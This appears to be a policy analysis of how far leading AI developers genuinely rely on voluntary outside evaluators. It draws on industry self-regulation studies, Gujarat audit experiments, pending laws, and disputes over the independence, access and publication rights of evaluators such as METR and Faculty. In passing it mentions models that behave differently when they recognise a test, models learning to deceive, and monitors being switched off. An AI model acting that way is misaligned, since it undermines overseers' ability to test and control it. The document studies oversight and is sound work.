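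The nuclear industry did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox point out that nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition. Leading AI developers are similar in number to the nuclear operators, but they compete at least as hard as chemical companies do, and no American regulator has comparable routine powers over them.

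By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. He also says effective programmes share features such as clear and impartial evaluation, and discipline backed by campaign groups or the threat of regulation. A weak scheme can evidently become stronger, which gives some support to OpenAI's description of its November agreements as a first phase. But the chemical industry took more than a decade to improve its scheme, and its critics could use a public register of emissions.

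### ISO 14001

Adding an outside check doesn't solve the problem by itself. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's environmental effects, and companies usually hire an outside certifier to confirm that they meet it. Like Responsible Care, the standard covers procedures and sets no limit on pollution. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that certified facilities overall had no better environmental performance than uncertified ones, but that those that had implemented the standard well performed better than uncertified ones.

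According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), the weak implementers had invested little time or money in maintaining and updating their systems and performed about the same as firms with no certificate. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate for a system its staff had largely stopped using.

Some certificates may reflect real improvements even if the average effect is roughly zero. Suppose 30 of 100 certified factories implement the standard well and cut their pollution by 10 per cent, while the other 70 change nothing. The average cut is 3 per cent, which a study could easily miss. But well-managed factories may both implement standards properly and pollute less for other reasons, in which case the certificate changed little even for them.

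At a December 2026 panel reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that lawmakers must first decide what an AI audit would measure, and suggested borrowing from bodies such as the one that publishes ISO 14001. He is right that an audit needs something definite to measure. But if the resulting standard requires only that a developer have a process for handling dangerous capabilities, the environmental evidence suggests that certificates will be weak evidence that its models are safe.

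### When companies kept their promises to regulate themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when promises to self-regulate lead to better conduct, using a sample of American industrial facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

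Close watching differs from an explicit threat because a factory can expect frequent inspections without facing a penalty for anything in particular. Short and Toffel's explanation is that managers who are watched but not threatened can still see the commitment as their own, whereas a manager who signs to escape a penalty has less reason to continue once the threat passes. They conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

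An earlier paper by the same two researchers found something similar in a self-policing programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), facilities that joined had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators then inspected them less. The researchers found strong evidence of both effects at facilities with clean records and none at those with worse records. The prospect of fewer inspections gives a company a reason to join for show, although regulators apparently did not inspect companies with bad records any less.

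AI developers meet Short and Toffel's conditions only in part. Journalists and state prosecutors follow them closely, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new Democratic majorities in Congress plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. But the United States has no routine inspection of AI companies comparable to clean-air inspection, where inspectors can enter a factory and take measurements. As for threats, Amodei and Altman both made their pledges in September, before California sued OpenAI. The timing counts slightly in favour of both pledges, though by then both companies could see regulation coming.

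### What the law already requires

An observer should set aside whatever the law required the developer to do, because a compelled act is weak evidence of the developer's attitude. At the end of 2026, Europe and California both regulated outside evaluation fairly lightly, so this excludes little there.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter commits signatories to bringing in qualified independent evaluators, unless a model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. Signing is voluntary, and developers that don't sign can show compliance in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed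 in 2025, while Meta refused. A signatory that hires an evaluator for a new model is partly keeping an existing commitment, so the hiring reveals less about its attitude to evaluators than it would for a company outside the Code. Refusing to sign is also weak evidence about that attitude, because a company may have legal objections to other parts of the Code.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use any. An observer should therefore give a developer credit for the outside evaluation it reports, but not for reporting it, since the law requires that.

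A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go much further. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would need a yearly independent audit of whether it follows its own safety framework, and would have to publish a redacted version of the audit report. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to retain a government-licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's measures reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend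 work on the model.

This design deals with several weaknesses of Responsible Care. The verifier would assess results as well as procedures, and a regulator would back it, much as one backed the nuclear institute. Developers that broke the rules could be liable for up to $1 million per violation per day.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The original bill would have blocked new state duties on audits and incident reporting, but on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group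 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Two of the three speakers on the panel that Keith covered did not expect a comprehensive federal AI law within a year, and the third questioned how comprehensive any legislation would be.

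Congress could also weaken the existing rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes another bill that would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development, possibly including those on frontier developers.

### Compelled audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU already requires audits of some companies that build AI, because they also own large social networks or search engines. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit checks whether the platform meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates. The platform picks the auditor, subject to rules on independence. In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, Meta and Google used the accounting firm EY, and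 X used FTI Consulting.

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, whether the platform fails one duty or twenty, so the individual conclusions are much more informative.

Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor also recommends changes, and the platform has a month to respond in an implementation report. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the problem. It must later publish both reports. Observers can therefore see where the platform and its auditor disagreed and what the platform did about it, which they need to know to measure deference. The voluntary AI arrangements impose no such general duty to respond.

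Acceptances in these reports are still weak evidence of reliance. The recommendations concern legal duties, and the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching them, so even a company with no interest in its auditor's opinion has a strong reason to agree. A month is also too short to do more than promise most changes. Whether the same problem reappears in the next year's audit is more informative, although a large engineering project can legitimately take longer than a year. A reasoned refusal may show more engagement than a quick acceptance, because someone at the company had to think about the recommendation.

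### The 2023 White House commitments

There is also direct evidence of what AI companies do after making promises that nobody enforces. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, the first of which was to test their models internally and externally. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

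The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed about a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and 11 companies scored zero.

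The 53 per cent figure is not the share of promises that companies kept, because silence counted as failure, and a company may have good security reasons for not describing how it guards its weights. Some of the low scorers also do little model development, so the commitment hardly suited them. The scores can be too generous as well, because a company earned the point for external testing whether or not it changed anything afterwards. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish reports showing whether the commitments changed what they did. Without such reports, readers can't tell whether even a company with a perfect score promised only what it already did.

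Since the scoring ended, California has turned some voluntary reporting into a legal duty, and evaluators have gained much deeper access to Anthropic and OpenAI. A new scoring would probably find more outside testing, though part of the rise in disclosure would be compliance with the law. The newest pledge, the 2026 Accord, has some of the old defects. Wang and colleagues wanted commitments to be precise and open to public checking, and the Accord's clause on evaluators is too vague to meet that standard. All of the Accord's six signatories except xAI had also signed the earlier commitments.

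### A starting figure

Evidence from other industries suggests a starting estimate below one half. Members of Responsible Care did no better than other companies, and neither did the average holder of an ISO 14001 certificate, although a group of serious adopters did do better. AI developers are watched more closely than most chemical companies were, which is a reason to raise the estimate somewhat, but they have no agreed measure of safety comparable to pounds of emissions, which is a reason to lower it. About 30 per cent seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that a leading developer genuinely relies on an outside body it uses voluntarily. This figure is a judgement that can't be calculated from the studies, and anything from 15 to 50 per cent is defensible.

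The starting estimate should be the same for every developer. A company's past conduct and the terms it gives its evaluators matter, but as evidence for adjusting that estimate later. An observer who raises the starting estimate because of Anthropic's access agreement, and then also treats the agreement as evidence, has counted it twice.

The starting estimate matters most when there is little other evidence. After one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, an observer who began at 15 per cent reaches 35 per cent, and one who began at 50 per cent reaches 75 per cent. After three such pieces, they reach 83 and 96 per cent, if the pieces are independent. An evaluator's appointment, the press release announcing it and the chief executive's interview about it would count as one piece.

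## Checking who chose the reviewer and who pays

A developer that wants a lenient review can choose a reviewer it expects to be lenient, and stop paying one that turns out to be strict. AI developers choose their own outside evaluators and pay some of them, so an observer can start adjusting the estimate with those two facts. The best evidence that choice and payment affect what a reviewer reports comes from pollution audits in India.

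### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories that could cause serious pollution. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, took pollution readings and reported them to the state regulator. Among other safeguards in the rules, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements.

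Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 factories in two regions that had to have these audits. About half kept the old system, and the rest got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
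- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

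Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

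The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This estimate is less certain because a few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of it. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings lowers it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

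The experiment had too few factories to test each part of the new system separately, so nobody knows what random assignment would have achieved without back-checks, or what central payment would have achieved if factories had still picked their auditors. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. With back-checks alone, for example, a reputation for leniency would still have helped an auditor get rehired. Only the accuracy bonus started at a different time from the other parts. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers did not randomise that timing.

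### How far the result applies to AI

Voluntary AI evaluation looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. According to Reuters, experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Nobody assigns evaluators at random or pays them from a central pool. Two evaluators sometimes look at the same model, but nobody routinely repeats a random share of one evaluator's tests to check whether it reported the results accurately.

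The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator barely read the audit reports, and the auditors were selling a routine form at a price that didn't cover the work. AI evaluators publish under their own names for readers who know the subject. A lenient evaluator would also be more likely to choose easy tests, stop looking early or describe a worrying result mildly than to invent a number. Those practices would be harder to catch with a back-check than an invented number.

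Better reports may also have less effect without a regulator to act on them. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10 per cent of the factories in the year before the experiment, so factories had a reason to respond to accurate audits.

The experiment is also about whether a report is reliable, not whether the company that commissioned it was sincere. Gujarat's factories had to hire an auditor, but an AI developer has more choice. If a developer picks a reviewer with a conflict of interest over an equally capable one without, that is some evidence about its intentions. If every available reviewer has a conflict, the conflict is evidence only about how far to trust the report.

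### Faculty at Anthropic

Six days after Amodei promised to admit evaluators, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as the first. Faculty's work includes attacking models to find their flaws, assessing whether they behave as intended and testing their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but it says funding should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term, as quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

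The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Accenture could therefore lose more than its evaluation fee if it wrote a harsh report. It sells its clients advice on using Claude, and those clients might hesitate if Accenture's evaluators found Claude hard to control. Paying Faculty from a pooled fund would not remove this conflict. On the other hand, Accenture is a very large firm with a reputation to protect. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do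 similar work for other developers, which would make it less dependent on any one of them. But Gujarat's auditors also had several customers, and a reputation for leniency can bring in work when the customers are the companies under review.

Anthropic's choice has reasonable innocent explanations. No pooled fund exists, the nonprofit evaluators are small, and a consulting firm big enough to supply many evaluators quickly will probably have AI companies among its clients or suppliers. Anthropic also pointed out the funding problem itself and was negotiating with METR at the same time. If 60 per cent of genuine developers and 80 per cent of those using evaluators for show would hire a firm like Faculty, the likelihood ratio is 0.75, and the starting estimate of 30 per cent drops to about 24. These percentages are guesses, but a much larger drop seems hard to justify while Anthropic also uses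 an evaluator it does not pay.

### METR, Transluce and donor funding

METR reports that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading developers. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. In an earlier post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder described a looser policy that allowed some donations from such employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of METR's funding.

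Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR was not paid for its recent assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text, so a developer can influence a report it didn't pay for. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, also says it takes no payment from the developer for particular assessments.

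METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the developers' models, which they normally charge for by the token (a short piece of text). Some of this is unavoidable because an evaluator has to run the model it is testing, much as a pollution auditor has to get into the factory. But METR also uses free tokens for engineering and other research, and according to its founder's post, several developers gave it free access even when it was not conducting an evaluation. This additional use is closer to a gift, and if a developer withdrew it, METR would have to pay for it or do less research.

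METR could probably afford to replace some of it, as its funders have reportedly committed $71 million. An evaluator with that much funding can lose a developer's goodwill and still pay its staff. METR's *Why donate?* presents independent funding as part of how the organization keeps its research accurate, which seems right for direct pressure from developers. It is less clear whether donors can support enough evaluators for the whole industry. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who thinks evaluation needs "a viable business model". AI companies are the easiest source of more money.

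### What evaluators ask for themselves

On the day Anthropic announced the Faculty arrangement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a group of organisations that evaluate AI or work on evaluation. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

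The letter lists three minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator, it should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. The signatories also wanted funding to continue after unflattering findings, and they wanted several evaluators at each company who are free to say where they disagree.

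Faculty fails the condition on other business if Accenture is counted as a whole, and nothing public suggests that it fails the other two. METR meets all three, by its own account of its funding. The letter allows a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The Gujarat experiment might suggest that a stricter rule is needed. Factories there rarely needed a contract that made payment conditional on passing, because an auditor who failed them could expect less work the next year.

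The signatories included the head of Transluce and staff members of METR and SecureBio. They all signed in a personal capacity, but their organisations would face less competition if developers stopped using large consultancies. AFP reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. The condition on commercial ties is still sensible, and other fields have similar rules, but the signatories weren't neutral judges of Accenture.

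The letter offers AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, as an example of how to write down such conditions. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts, such as equity stakes, and complete a checklist that covers whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or its direct competitors. METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted it early. Disclosure lets readers judge a conflict but doesn't remove it, and readers learn only about the kinds of conflict the checklist covers.

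### Bak-Coleman's criticism

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's members are much less independent than they appear. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), posted on 28 November, maps the connections among AI companies, charities and the Forum's 12 members. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that those charities fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One METR board member, for instance, had been METR's chief operating officer and a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another member organisation had advised OpenAI and worked for a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if evaluators of oil companies had equivalent ties to BP and Shell.

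His test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment less after learning all this, and he notes that METR's conflict-of-interest policy uses a similar one. Many outsiders probably would. But shared funders could bias an evaluator in either direction. A donor with shares in Anthropic might want a gentle report, while a donor worried that AI could kill everyone might want an alarming one, and some donors may fit both descriptions. The map can't show which motive is stronger, or whether donors influence the findings at all.

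People involved with the Forum answered the first post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), posted on 3 December, looks for loopholes in AEF-1. The employment question covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation, so it misses those who have just left one or have a job offer from one, whereas the journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under review but not expressly by its competitors. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

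In one case Bak-Coleman cites, a person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at the company, yet METR could accurately answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. In another, a former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the checklist did not reveal that either. He also cites Anthropic's April 2025 investment in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's assessors, and notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

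The job talks show a real gap in AEF-1, but they are less damaging to METR than they first sound, because Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own disclosures, which the checklist didn't require. Taking that person off the assessment would have been better still, although few people understand a frontier developer's systems well enough to review them, and developers are an obvious place for those people to work before or afterwards. A rule against recent employees would deprive evaluators of some of their best staff, but it is hard to see a good argument against the much lighter burden of banning reviewers from negotiating for a job with the company under review.

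There seems to have been no detailed public reply to the second post in the days after it appeared. METR's existing statements address part of the criticism, since it bars donations from developers' employees and has disclosed some embarrassing ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR with candour but thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require it to withdraw. METR's statements don't address the point about donors' investments, but it could do so by listing its largest donors' known stakes in AI companies.

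### Wanting to be invited back

A reviewer that takes no money can still have a reason to soften its findings. METR, SecureBio and Transluce exist to study advanced models, and they can do much less of that if developers deny them access. Gyges argued in September that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Under the access agreement that followed a month later, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but that does not by itself oblige Anthropic to keep METR on.

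Suppose another year of access is worth 10 to an evaluator, and a harsh report would cut its chance of being invited back from 90 to 60 per cent. The evaluator would then lose 3 on average by reporting harshly. Suppose also that it would lose 20 in reputation if anyone found out it had softened the report. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the average loss from softening is only 2, so an evaluator that cares only about access and reputation would soften the report. At 20 per cent, that loss rises to 4, and the harsh report becomes the better choice. Back-checks like those used in Gujarat would help by raising the chance of discovery, and a guaranteed term would remove the loss from reporting harshly, at least until the term ended.

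Few evaluators would reason so coldly, but the same pressure can affect which of two defensible wordings seems fair. SecureBio, for example, has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. It is reasonable to try out a new evaluator before trusting it with more, and Anthropic may well want to reward rigour. But SecureBio knows while writing its review that Anthropic will decide whether to expand its access and publication rights.

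Dropping an evaluator can also hurt a developer's reputation. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical report, journalists would notice, because Anthropic's chief executive promised permanent access and named METR as an example. Anthropic could drop a less prominent evaluator more quietly by letting its contract expire, so METR's fame gives it some protection that SecureBio lacks. Having access to several developers also protects an evaluator, but only partly, because the others can see how it treated the one that dropped it.

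### Questions to ask about a reviewer

The table lists the questions an observer should ask about any reviewer. An answer can make the findings more believable but reveal little about the developer, often because someone else made the decision.

| Question | Answer that makes the findings more believable | What the answer reveals about the developer's intent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer? | A regulator, a random draw or another party the developer doesn't control | Nothing if the law required it. A good deal if the developer volunteered, since it gave up the chance to pick someone lenient. |
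| Who pays, and can the money stop after bad findings? | A pooled fund, donors, or the developer under terms it can't cancel | Little for now. With no pooled fund available, a sincere developer also has to pay directly or rely on donors. |
| What other business do they do together? | None, or too little to matter to either | A close business partner is a bad sign if an equally capable reviewer without such ties was available, and a weak one otherwise. |
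| Who are the reviewer's donors, and where do its staff come from and go? | Donors without large AI holdings, and no job talks during a review | Very little, because these are mostly the reviewer's decisions. |
| Who decides whether the reviewer comes back? | An outside party, or the developer only after a long fixed term | Giving up this power is a costly signal. Keeping it is ambiguous, since a sincere developer may want to replace a poor reviewer. |

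Checking who pays could soon become more informative. Anthropic has said that evaluators' funding should come from a pool, and it expects to put at least $1 billion into evaluation over five years. It could pay some of that into a fund it doesn't control without waiting for Congress. Agreeing on rules with competitors would take time, so the lack of such a fund a few months after the announcement means little. If there is still none in two years, and Anthropic has not proposed one, its stated preference for pooled funding will look less sincere.

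## Reading the contract: what the reviewer may see and publish

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can report only what its contract lets it see and publish. These terms largely determine whether a review could hurt the developer, and so whether a developer that wanted one only for show would agree to it. In the earlier example, a tough review cost such a developer 13, more than the 10 it would gain from being believed, and a right to redact the worst passages cut the cost to 7. Limiting what the reviewer can see works almost as well. If the contract keeps the reviewer away from half of what the developer has neglected, the chance of a bad finding falls from 50 to 25 per cent and the cost falls from 13 to 8, so the developer signs.

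A generous clause in a contract may achieve little if another clause is restrictive. Suppose a developer has one serious problem. There is a 60 per cent chance that the problem falls within the agreed scope, a 50 per cent chance that the reviewer then finds it in the time available, and an 80 per cent chance that the published report then describes it clearly enough for readers to recognise. Together, these give the public a 24 per cent chance of learning about the problem. Giving up every redaction would raise that only to 30 per cent, so a developer that has kept the scope narrow risks little extra exposure by allowing full publication.

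### How a contract can weaken a review

Until recently, developers often gave outside evaluators only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, points out that a model can do serious harm while the company is still using it internally, and that the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. It was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion, but the argument seems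 right for any risk that arises before release.

Time limits can matter as much as access. METR and Redwood Research first planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to Reuters. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Under a strict two-day limit, they would have had to write their report from incomplete records.

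Some of what an evaluator needs to know may not be in any record. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's report for Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An engineer might know that colleagues switch off a slow monitor before deadlines, but she is less likely to mention it with her manager in the room. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, Reuters reported.

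Publication clauses vary considerably in strength. A developer with a veto can suppress a whole report, while one with a redaction right can remove parts of it. A developer with a right to delay can hold a report until after a product launch, when it can no longer affect the decision to launch. Even a right to comment can change a report. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

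An evaluator that can't remove these limits can at least ask for the right to tell readers about them. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a summer exercise at OpenAI in which METR and Redwood did not fully have that right. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a mild passage described a minor problem or had been harsher before redaction. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

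### The October negotiations

Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted tighter control over publication than their public statements suggested. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. A week later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's reports.

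Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI also disputed part of the account, saying it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

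These answers are consistent with much of what the sources described. Anthropic did not deny seeking control in some of its discussions, and OpenAI could have sought control over part of a report without wanting to approve the full text. OpenAI's account of its standard practice also fits poorly with the summer exercise, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. But the sources were anonymous, and any who were on the evaluators' side would have had a reason to pressure the companies.

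An innocent explanation is that the companies' lawyers started with their usual contract. Reuters saw an existing agreement that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and noted that technology companies typically impose such terms on firms they work with. Amodei may have made his promise before anyone had worked out how to write it into a contract. The early drafts still count a little against both companies because they show what each asked for before the evaluators pushed back, but the final terms should count for more.

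### The case for trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep some things from the public, and a few from evaluators too. Reuters' sources said the companies feared that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The fear is plausible because METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A leaked training method could erase a developer's lead and speed up a less careful competitor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information relevant to the company's safety work would be useful to malicious actors.

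Evaluators often need the information that competitors would most like to have. Details of how a developer rewards a model during training are commercially valuable, but they may also explain why the model has learned to deceive. A rival could learn about the developer's strategy from the amount of computing power used to build a new model, and an evaluator could use the same figure to help estimate how large a jump in ability to expect. Such facts are both secrets and safety information, so no general rule can sort them into one category or the other.

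The protections the companies discussed have drawbacks. One proposal was to have the developer's employees observe embedded teams at work, which would make it harder for other employees to speak freely. Another would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would remove an obvious route for leaks but make the evaluators more dependent on a single company.

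Anthropic's arrangement with METR protects the company without preventing METR from evaluating the company's competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the embedded team works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

A developer that only wants to protect its secrets should be willing to let an evaluator report that something is wrong without giving the technical details. It could define in advance which categories of information are secret, and let the evaluator say publicly when it thinks a redaction was unjustified. Accepting these terms would be fairly good evidence that the developer takes review seriously, at least if the categories are narrow and the evaluator is willing to object, because a developer that wanted review only for show could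 no longer remove an embarrassing passage by calling it confidential.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the highest. Its six staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the risk of misaligned models. The published terms don't limit METR to a list of approved interviewees.

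Customer data, legally privileged material, and the models' architecture (how their internal parts are arranged) stay off limits. Excluding customer data protects people who never agreed to an audit. Excluding privileged material is also ordinary, although a company could abuse this by having its lawyers investigate an embarrassing incident. The architecture exclusion is the hardest to judge. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, the company's monitors would become less useful, and an evaluator would want to know. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details after internal approval when there is a strong enough reason, but this leaves the decision with Anthropic.

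METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's consent. Anthropic can require redactions only in what it calls narrow, predefined categories. METR may describe these redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

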